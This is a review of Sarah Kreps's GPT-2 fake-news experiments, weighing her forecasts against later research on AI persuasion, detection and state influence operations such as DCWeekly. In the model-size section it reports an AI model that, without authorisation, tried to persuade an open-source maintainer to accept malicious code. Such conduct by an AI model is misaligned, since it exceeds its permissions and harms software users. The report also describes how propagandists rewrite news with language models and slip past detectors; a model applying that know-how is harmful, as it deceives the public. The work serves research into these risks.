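# Sarah Kreps's early warnings about AI disinformation and nonstate actors, checked against the evidence since 2022

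## What the GPT-2 news experiments found and what their authors predicted

Sarah Kreps is a political scientist at Cornell University. Between 2019 and 2021 she ran experiments on whether people believe news stories written by a computer program, and she published warnings about what propagandists, criminals and armed groups would do with such programs. Her co-authors on the experiments were Miles McCain, founder of the transparency group Politiwatch, and Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, the company that built the program they tested. All of this work predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, so the warnings can now be checked against several years of evidence.

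Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to sway an audience's opinions or behaviour. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or voice recording of something that did not happen. Nonstate actors are people or groups not tied directly to a government. Kreps uses the term mostly for terrorists, insurgents, cartels, criminal hackers and lone individuals, and she wrote about them in a 2021 report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

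### GPT-2 and its staged release

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a prompt. Given the opening of a news story, it writes more of the story. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, came in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT or Claude are newer and far bigger.

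OpenAI at first held back the larger GPT-2 models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company worried that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI released the smallest model in February 2019, the 355-million-parameter model in May, the 774-million-parameter model in August and the full model in November, and studied the risks between releases. Cornell, one of four outside partners, was to study how readers respond to the models' text, so OpenAI gave Kreps and McCain early access under a non-disclosure agreement.

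### The pilot

Kreps and McCain reported their pilot study in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, in an article now also available from Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They wanted to imitate a human propagandist who writes the opening of a false story and has GPT-2 write the rest. They took the first two paragraphs of a real New York Times report about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, had the publicly available GPT-2 write 20 continuations, and kept the three that seemed most convincing. They then recruited 500 people online, who all read the two opening paragraphs followed by either the rest of the Times article or one of the three synthetic versions.

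Of the people who read the real Times article, 83% called it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible synthetic version and 58% for the least credible. About a quarter of the people who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the proportion was about the same for the least credible synthetic version. About 125 people read each version, so each credibility percentage has a margin of error of seven to nine points. The 11-point gap between the real article and the most credible synthetic version is therefore probably real, but its true size could be much smaller or larger.

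The synthetic stories, which are in the *Appendix* (2020) to the later paper, are worse than those percentages suggest. In one, an ambassador speaks of "legitimate game-show celebrations". Another puts the congressman Ted Lieu in charge of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. The third gives DPRK, the initials of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The *Appendix* cites the Lieu and DPRK errors as examples of those that led the researchers to discard stories, yet both are in the texts it lists as shown to readers. So the filter was looser than described, and a majority in every group still found its story credible. The respondents may have been gullible, or they may have skimmed, as people often do when taking paid surveys or reading news on a phone.

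### Three experiments

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Brundage expanded the pilot into three experiments. They ran all three between July and October 2019 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks.

One experiment kept the ship story and varied the size of the model. The pilot seems to have been its first wave, since the design and the texts match. In two further waves of about 500 people each, the authors added the 774-million and 1.5-billion models, prompted with either one or two sentences of the Times article. They again picked the best outputs by hand. Solaiman and colleagues reported, in round figures, that readers found the 355-million model's stories credible about 66% of the time and those of the two larger models around 75% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the real article. One story from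 the 774-million model scored higher than the Times article. Models had little room to improve on this test, because about a quarter of readers do not find the New York Times credible either.

The immigration experiment was the largest, with 1,506 respondents, and it dealt with politics. The authors chose three real stories about a caravan of Central American migrants, from the Huffington Post on the left, the Associated Press in the centre and Fox News on the right. They prepared three versions of each, which were the original, a continuation that the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated from the original's first sentence, and the same continuation under a warning. Each respondent read one of the nine texts, chosen at random. Two people ranked 20 outputs for grammar, style, factual slips and coherence, and the authors used the top-ranked one. Even so, the Associated Press continuation ends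 by describing an unrelated meeting held by the president of Ukraine.

Respondents rated the story's credibility, then said whether immigration should rise or fall and whether they favoured expanding the wall on the Mexican border. In a 2021 summary for the American Political Science Association, Kreps and colleagues reported that partisans found the original from their own side most credible, although no story was headed with an outlet's name. The warning made Republicans more doubtful of the Huffington Post version. It also lowered Democrats' trust in that version but did not change their view of the Fox version, which they already distrusted. None of the texts changed attitudes to immigration or to the wall, which Republicans supported and Democrats opposed whatever they had read.

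The experiment behind that null result could easily have missed a swing in opinion of a few percentage points, though it would have revealed a large one. It divided nine texts among 1,506 people, so each text had about 167 readers. By the party shares in the *Appendix*, only about 47 of those were Republicans and 78 were Democrats. There was also just one synthetic text per slant, so an apparent effect of slant may be an effect of that particular text. The warning mentioned doctored images, false attributions and quotations out of context along with AI-generated content, so readers may have been reacting to a general alarm about fake news. They never saw the warning attached to a real story, so the experiment can't show how much it would have damaged a true story's credibility.

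The last experiment removed the human editor. OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of the ship article. A short script deleted advertisements, newsletter invitations and unfinished final sentences, but nobody threw out bad stories. Then 609 people, about 200 per model, each read a different story. This setup was closer to the case that worried people most, in which a machine produces propaganda and no one checks it.

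Here the authors used an index of perceived credibility, meaning how believable readers say a text is. Readers rated their story from 1 to 4 on how believable, how accurate and how clear it was. The three ratings add up to something between 3 and 12, and subtracting 2 gives a scale from 1 to 10. The paper's averages are 6.65 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.93 for the full one. To see what 6.93 means, add the 2 back and divide by three:

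(6.93 + 2) / 3 ≈ 2.98

A 3 on each item means "somewhat", as in "somewhat believable", so the average reader rated an unedited GPT-2 story just below somewhat believable, accurate and clear. The two largest models differed by 0.21 on the index, or 0.07 of a point per item.

Readers' comments partly explain this. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. One respondent judged a story by the smallest of the three models to be "very well researched". Another objected that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some people suspected fake news, but none of them suspected that the author was a machine.

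Kreps and McCain's October 2019 appendix to the OpenAI report gives the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07, but the paper gives 6.65. (The largest model's score also changed trivially, from 6.91 to 6.93.) Neither that appendix nor the paper's explains the change. The discrepancy matters because the 774-million model averaged 6.72, so more than doubling the model's size clearly improved credibility if 6.07 is right, but made almost no difference if 6.65 is. The *Appendix* also compares the full spread of scores for these two models and finds a sharp difference: at some point on the scale, the cumulative shares of readers are 61 percentage points apart. That is very hard to reconcile with averages of 6.65 and 6.72, and difficult even with 6.07. A change in coding or scaling between versions is a plausible cause. Until someone reruns the data, the safer conclusion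 is that the two larger models scored about the same and the smallest scored worse by an uncertain amount.

### What the experiments left open

Kreps and colleagues concluded in their abstract that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text". But they had asked participants whether a story was credible, not who wrote it. A reader can find a story credible while suspecting a machine wrote it, or doubt a story while assuming a human did. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had 1,054 participants judge both who wrote an article and whether it was legitimate, and found that they could not reliably tell machine text from human text. The 2020 conclusion may well be correct, but it went further than the 2020 data.

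The design also favored GPT-2 because humans wrote the opening sentences, and those sentences were true. The United States really had seized the ship. A true opening by a Times reporter makes the text that follows more credible. In the scheme Kreps and McCain feared, the opening would be false, and the machine would add text to make it look like news. We can't tell from the experiments whether a false opening would work as well.

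Each person read one text once, with no byline and no friend recommending it, whereas influence operations rely on repetition and on who appears to be speaking. The sample was also unrepresentative. More than half of the respondents had college degrees, compared with about a third of Americans, and Democrats far outnumbered Republicans. College graduates and Democrats were harder to convince in this data, so a representative sample would probably have believed the texts somewhat more.

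### How OpenAI used the results

OpenAI cited the pilot in August 2019, when it released the 774-million-parameter model. It said it was "generally more cautious about releasing language models" because 72% was so close to 83%. In November it cited the experiment with unedited stories as a reason to release the full model. Readers had scored the full model at 6.91 and the smaller one, already public, at 6.72. OpenAI called the gain marginal and said it was therefore "more inclined to release the 1.5B model". It was also influenced by the lack of strong evidence of misuse and by other groups' release of larger models in the meantime.

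The reasoning is sound for a single release, since a propagandist who can already download a model that scores 6.72 gains little from one that scores 6.91. But if each new model is compared only with the last one released, every release can look harmless, however much the models have improved since the first. An average is also a doubtful measure of danger, because a propagandist can pick the best of 20 outputs and ignore the rest. The evidence on the best outputs was mixed. Nineteen readers gave the full model top marks on all three items, against 14 for the smaller model, but the two had tied when the stories were hand-picked.

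### The predictions

The authors stated some forecasts and implied others through findings they expected to hold. Their forecasts about text are listed below.

- Disinformation "will become cheaper, more prevalent, and more automated", Kreps and McCain wrote in the article that Majalla reprinted. These are three claims. Cost and automation concern how propagandists work. Prevalence concerns how much machine-written falsehood circulates, which is a different quantity from how much of it people see or believe.
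- Russia would take up the technology. Kreps and colleagues called this a "logical next step" for a state that already paid people to post propaganda. The natural reading is that Russian operators use language models in real campaigns, whether or not the campaigns work.
- Exposure to machine-written text "does little to change individuals' policy views". This is a finding about one GPT-2 article, and it becomes a prediction only when someone applies it to later models. A conversation with a chatbot is a different treatment from an article, and the two need separate verdicts.
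- Partisan targeting is viable, because "partisanship affects the perceived credibility of the story". The test is whether tailoring a text to a group makes it work better than an untailored one. In their 2021 summary Kreps and colleagues left open whether "content tailored to resonate with or aggravate particular groups" would turn into real influence.
- Later models were "unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more capable", Kreps and colleagues wrote. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.
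- Two defences held promise, media literacy and detection by language models themselves. Kreps and McCain's results gave "further reason to invest in educating the public", in the words of Solaiman and colleagues.
- "The public will lose trust in the media and other institutions" once synthetic text floods the internet. This one is again from *Foreign Affairs*.

Some of these forecasts are harder to test than they look, including the one about later models. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 successor, as "orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-2". That description is consistent with the forecast if "powerful" refers to size (GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters) and "capable" to how credible the output seems. But a model that starts at 6.93 on a scale that stops at 10 can never become many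 times more credible, so on that reading the forecast could not fail. It can be tested only as a claim about what models can do in general.

The forecast about trust is similarly hard to test. Kreps and McCain wrote that people might come to discount everything they read, "or worse", that they would believe it and foreign governments would sway them cheaply. These two outcomes cover most of what could happen. A test would have to show that trust fell and that synthetic text was a cause. The cause is harder to show, because Americans' trust in the media was already declining in 2019.

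A study that finds no change in policy views would support the two authors' forecast, but it would not rule out most of the danger they described. In the Brookings commentary, they pointed out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, the company behind much of the online meddling in the 2016 American election, was trying to harden existing attitudes rather than convert anyone. They also worried about so much noise "that citizens just stop listening".

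The authors' partners at OpenAI were less hopeful about detection. The company's detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 about 95% of the time, but in August 2019 OpenAI had said that a deployed system would likely need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would label 50 of every thousand human-written articles as machine-written.

### How the verdicts work

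Each prediction gets one of four verdicts. It is "borne out" if direct evidence shows that it happened roughly as described, and "partly borne out" if only part of it happened or if it happened on a much smaller scale than the wording implies. It is "not borne out" if researchers looked where the effect should have appeared and did not find it, and "not yet testable" if nobody has been able to look properly. The last two are easy to confuse, especially with covert campaigns, where a lack of known cases may mean only that the operators were careful.

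Hardly any of the warnings included a date or a probability. A forecast without a date can't be proved wrong, because disinformation that "will become" cheaper could still do so at any later time. Without a probability, readers can't tell a confident forecast from a passing mention of a possibility, and Kreps and her co-authors often wrote "may" and "could". This report therefore applies a crude deadline of late 2026, about seven years after the pilot, to every prediction. Each verdict states the reading of the claim on which it rests, and where a narrow reading and a broad one give different results, the report includes both.

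Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. OpenAI delayed GPT-2, monitored forums for misuse and paid attention to Kreps's figures partly because people shared her fears. If a predicted harm did not appear, the forecast may have been wrong, or someone may have acted on it in time, and the record will often not show which happened.

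## Whether machine-written news is believed and whether it changes minds

### Belief

The 2020 experiments measured credibility but not whether readers could tell if a person or a machine wrote a story. Researchers have since tested both using much better models than GPT-2.

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested whether people could tell machine-written disinformation from human writing. They designed an imaginary British influence operation with four kinds of text: the opening of a false news article, a biography for a fake social media account, a post complaining about the news, and a reply agreeing with the post. Thirteen models and a team of people wrote examples of each. In 2024, 2,340 people in the UK sorted the texts into human and machine, each seeing one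 model's texts mixed with an equal amount of human writing. For nine of the 13 models, participants took the machine's texts for human more than half the time. Meta's Llama 3 had the highest rate, at 62%, and both Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro were taken for human more often than the human writers were. The design made machine text easier to spot, since each participant saw 15 texts of each kind from the same model and had a good chance to notice its patterns.

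Readers can think a person wrote a text and still not believe it. The broadest evidence on belief is *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based scientific consortium. It pools 60 results from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, more recent studies report higher credibility for AI-written text, while people have grown more sceptical of deepfakes and other fake images. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), go further, writing that people now often find false machine-written text more believable than the truth.

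The trend deserves some caution, because the studies used different texts and topics, and most took place in the United States and Western Europe. Results also conflict on whether AI-written falsehoods are more believable than human-written ones. Among the earlier experiments that Williams and colleagues review, one by Spitale and colleagues found that readers recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them, while one by Bashardoust and colleagues found that readers rated AI-written fake news as less accurate than human-written fake news. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, a digest of research, describes a case in which GPT-4 answered audience questions in the name of real panellists from the British television programme *Question Time*, and nearly 1,000 people rated its answers as more authentic than the panellists' actual answers.

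The evidence supports the 2020 claim about belief if it means that readers find machine text about as credible as comparable human text and usually can't tell the two apart. That doesn't mean they believe most of what they read. When Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed Americans real foreign propaganda, only 38.7% called it trustworthy, and GPT-3's imitations scored about the same.

### Single articles and posts

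That propaganda experiment is also the best test of whether one machine-written article changes minds. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 8,221 American adults conducted in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The researchers took six real articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, then had it write three new versions. Each respondent first said whether they agreed with the main point on four of the six topics without reading anything. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and said whether they agreed with its main point.

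| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles per topic from the edited prompt | 52.7% |

The last row probably overstates GPT-3's effect. The researchers chose the best articles using the same survey answers they then averaged, and the highest of three noisy scores is partly luck. The rest of the table is solid, and it shows that unedited articles from a 2020 model had most of the effect of human-written ones.

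Kreps and colleagues, by contrast, found no change in views on immigration. Their groups were small, but still large enough to reveal a 19-point jump. One likely reason for the different results is that the topics differed. Goldstein and colleagues used claims that few Americans had an opinion on, such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall, or whether the United States had attacked Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region, so readers had little to go on except the article. On immigration, most people already had a view, and it usually matched their party's. The questions also differed. Goldstein and colleagues asked about the claim the article had just made, while Kreps and colleagues showed people a news story about a caravan and then asked whether immigration should rise or fall. A reader could believe everything in that story without changing their view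 on immigration policy.

An experiment with more familiar falsehoods fits this explanation. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) took posts that campaigners had copied and pasted across many accounts and had ChatGPT reword them so that they no longer looked identical. Some posts claimed that the 2020 American election was stolen, and others that elites were exploiting the Covid-19 pandemic for profit and power. Among 1,200 participants, neither the copied nor the reworded posts significantly raised belief in the claims. The reworded posts did make participants think that more people agreed with the campaign's story, especially if they knew little about the topic. An experiment that measured only participants' own opinions would miss this subtler influence.

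Entrenched views can change, though. Williams and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4's messages on political issues persuaded people. Those messages were arguments, whereas the 2020 texts were news stories.

The evidence on single texts partly supports the forecast that machine-written text "does little to change individuals' policy views". The forecast holds for a news story or post on a subject where people have already taken sides, but it is badly wrong for unfamiliar claims.

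### Conversations

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. The 2020 design could not test this kind of persuasion, but two large studies of it appeared together in December 2025: *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* in *Nature*, led by Hause Lin, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* in *Science*, led by Kobi Hackenburg. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) summarises both.

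In the American part of the *Nature* study, more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts that at roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. As with articles, the effect was larger where people held their views less firmly. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half.

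The *Science* study also found that chatbots persuaded people more when they made more checkable claims that sounded factual. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used that finding in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to set up a contest between frontier models and people who are unusually good at persuasion. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the AI moved their ratings about 13 points. Ordinary online workers managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

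The AI beat the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, and were hardly more likely to think a persuader was lying when that persuader made more false claims.

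This is more worrying than anything in the 2020 experiments, and *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) confirms it. The researchers had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about, and found that arguing against the theories was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for them. But a later correction reversed the effect of the arguments for conspiracies, instructing the model to be accurate made it far less effective at promoting them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so.

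Kreps found no effect on views about immigration, but Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that chatbots significantly reduced polarisation among Americans on both immigration policy and the war in Ukraine. In the first of his two experiments, the reduction was 20 percentage points and lasted at least a month.

Most of the effect seems to fade eventually. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The pattern for behaviour was similar. AI had persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable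 effect on a new donation.

A bigger problem with applying these results to politics is that the researchers paid people to sit through the argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Almost everyone in a survey experiment receives the message, but outside an experiment people can close the window or never open it.

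Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without a captive audience by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

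Some of that gap may come from timing, since the open conversation came at the end and much of a 21-point shift would probably have faded within months. A covert chatbot that steered people towards the topic might also do better than one that waited for them to raise it. But a propagandist who had secretly altered a popular chatbot would mostly have to wait to avoid notice, and the chatbot that waited had very little effect. Tadepalli (2026) concludes more generally, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that persuasion in studies has not turned into persuasion in the world. The field experiment is the best support for that view so far, though it covered a single policy.

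One good experiment supports the forecast for chatbots that slip politics into everyday use, but the evidence does not bear it out for the conversations people actually have with persuasive chatbots.

### Model size

Kreps and colleagues also wrote that later models were "unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more capable". They were right if that means capable of writing a convincing short text. In another study summarised by Williams and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive messages from 24 models and found that the larger models were only marginally better. The improvement came from completing the task, meaning writing coherent text that stayed on topic. GPT-2 often failed at this, but once a model does it every time, making the model larger adds little.

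The measure also has a natural limit, and GPT-3 was already within four points of real propaganda in 2021. Short texts may not show what the newer models are good at. The AI that beat world champions lost its advantage over coached debaters when it was restricted to about 50 words at a time, and most tests of a single short message place a similar restriction on every model.

In conversation, persuasiveness still depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven current models on 19,145 people. They found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

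The evidence does not support the forecast as a claim about capability in general. Capability has no agreed unit, so nobody can count the orders of magnitude, but models have clearly changed in kind. GPT-2 often lost track of its subject within a page. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while working on a cybersecurity challenge in the summer of 2026, tried without authorisation to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

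### Targeting

The case for partisan targeting began with the finding that people trust a story more when it leans their way, and that finding has held up. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, and told some of them beforehand that the model was biased against their party. The warning cut persuasion by 28%, and those who saw it argued back more.

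The evidence that tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive is weak. In the GPT-4 experiment mentioned above, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model personal data about each reader, and the tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than the untailored ones. Goldstein and colleagues found that a single version of each article worked about equally well across parties, age groups and news habits. One possible reason is that presenting many claims works on nearly everyone, so knowing the reader adds little. The 2026 contest with debaters hints at this, since human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, careful listening or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

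However, even without a profile, a chatbot tailors its arguments to some extent by adapting to what the person types, and a study that adds or removes personal data can't measure that effect. Choosing the right audience may also matter more than rewriting the text. Dash and colleagues found that the reworded posts raised belief in the exact false claims more among Republicans, who were already more inclined to believe them, than among Democrats. The result was barely statistically significant and came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, so it is only a lead for further research.

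The targeting forecast is partly borne out: partisanship does affect what people find credible, but personalising a message has so far added little.

### Media literacy and detectors

In 2019, "educating the public" could reasonably mean teaching people to notice mistakes, because GPT-2 made so many. Current models make fewer mistakes that a casual reader would catch, and training of that general kind has had disappointing results. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, in the *International Journal of Communication*, showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Viewers became more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling false news from true. Kreps and McCain had feared a similar loss of trust on a larger scale, but in this study the educational videos caused it.

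Practice with an AI assistant may not help either. EU DisinfoLab describes a month-long MIT Media Lab study in which discussing news with a chatbot made people 21% more accurate at the time. By the fourth week, their accuracy without the chatbot had fallen 15.3% below its starting level.

Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them has worked much better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave people a few sentences explaining that someone can prompt a language model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by about 48% without significantly lowering trust in AI in general. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear further difference. *Toward Meaningful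 Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) has a similar result from 60 British policy issues, where disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion and a simple label did little.

The evidence on warnings about articles is mixed. The International Panel's meta-analysis found that explanations and reminders given before people see false content reliably make it less credible, by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which an advance warning lowered trust in AI text generally but barely changed the influence of a misleading article. Debunking the article afterwards reduced its influence, but removed it only when combined with the warning. Perhaps a warning about motive works better in a conversation because the person can act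 on it immediately by pushing back.

In the experiments, the warning appeared just before the chatbot did. Propagandists won't provide such a warning, so someone else has to. A lesson that people learned at school or saw on a platform months earlier might be much less effective. The evidence therefore partly supports media literacy as a defence, mainly in the form of a timely warning that a chatbot may be trying to persuade.

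Automated detection has fared worse. State-of-the-art detectors failed to recognise Dash and colleagues' reworded posts as AI-written, even though GPT-3.5, which reworded them, was already an old model and rewording is about the simplest task a propagandist could give it. OpenAI had already judged its 2019 detector too weak for real use, and that one only had to detect text from GPT-2. The evidence does not support the hope that language models would be able to detect machine-written social media posts, which contain very few words for a detector to analyse. Full-length articles contain more, so it is less certain that detectors would fail on them too.

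## Whether propagandists took up language models and what they gained

### Adoption

Kreps and colleagues expected Russian propagandists to use language models, and they did. By September 2023, a Russian-linked website, DCWeekly, was rewriting news with OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ban on ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian content farm. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes other accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, produced large numbers of articles with Anthropic's Claude.

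Other governments' propagandists also used language models. In Iran, DiResta writes, state propagandists planned the funeral of the Supreme Leader with Claude's help and also had it draft a doctrine for influence campaigns. In June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that tried to steer American debates about technology policy. One group posted comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents which suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, has used generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

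The forecast was only that Russia would use the technology in real campaigns, and that has happened. It is much harder to tell how common such campaigns are. Most of the known cases were found when OpenAI or Anthropic examined its own users' accounts, and neither company can see a propagandist who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer. Banned users can also switch to other tools. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* mentions operators tied to Chinese law enforcement who continued with other tools when OpenAI's models refused to help.

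### DCWeekly

DCWeekly is the best evidence of what a propagandist gains from AI, because its operators switched to AI while the site was running and left a complete archive. They made the site look like an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a professional template. They used it to launder false stories, which means publishing them somewhere respectable-looking so that others will repeat them. One was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of the US Congress.

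The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November of that year, using posts downloaded before the exposure. Until 20 September, every story was copied almost word for word from a small set of other sites, chiefly the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit and Russia's state broadcaster RT. After that date, searches for the articles' wording found no match, but their facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had run the same day. One article from the first day of the change carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

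Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before that. They couldn't rule out that something else, such as the staff or the budget, changed at the same time. Leaked fragments show that the operators used AI not only to rewrite articles but also to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to steal.

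The finding that the site covered a wider range of topics is shakier. Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a program that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of a set number of topics, here 28. From those shares they calculated each article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article divides more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, though the paper calls it "almost twice". If the logarithms are natural, an article split about 92 to 8 between two topics would score 0.29, and one split about 83 to 17 would score 0.45. More importantly, the average measures variety within articles, so a site that ran 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score 0.

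The change in sources is better evidence. Before the switch, the operators needed articles that already had the slant they wanted, which limited them to a few hyperpartisan outlets. Afterwards they took stories from Fox News and Russian state media, and the model translated them where necessary and added the slant. Some articles still contained notes from the model, including one about the article's cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel, though this may have been an accident of the new process.

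Wack and colleagues tested whether quality suffered by surveying 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main point. The older ones did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant amount. Respondents rated the site about equally credible for both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operators therefore more than doubled their output with no detectable loss of persuasiveness, at least on Ukraine.

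The study has no data on how many real readers DCWeekly had, how much they read or whether they believed it. Its survey, like the persuasion experiments, paid people to read what they were shown. Wack and colleagues describe the stories that did spread, like the one about the yachts, as carefully crafted fictions. They think the rewritten news, which made up most of the site, served mainly to make it look genuine.

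Kreps had warned that language models would offer influence at low cost, without a troll farm like the Internet Research Agency's in St Petersburg. DCWeekly indirectly supports her claim about cost. Nobody outside the operation knows what it spent or how many people it employed, but within months of DCWeekly's exposure, several near-identical sites had appeared, posing as news outlets in American cities. Exposed sites had evidently become easy to replace, though this doesn't show whether they influenced readers.

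### Writing and distribution

*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI's first detailed report on covert campaigns that used its models, found in May 2024 that the campaigns had gained no significant audience from doing so. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo explained that propagandists can generate content but will struggle without a way to put it in front of people that seems credible (Michigan Public, 2024). The Decoder noted that none of the operations got above level 2 on a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads to wider audiences.

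Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 did much better. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the company rated a Russian campaign 5 and an Iranian one 4, the first it has classed as high-impact. Both had found a better way to distribute their content, as we would expect if distribution is the bottleneck.

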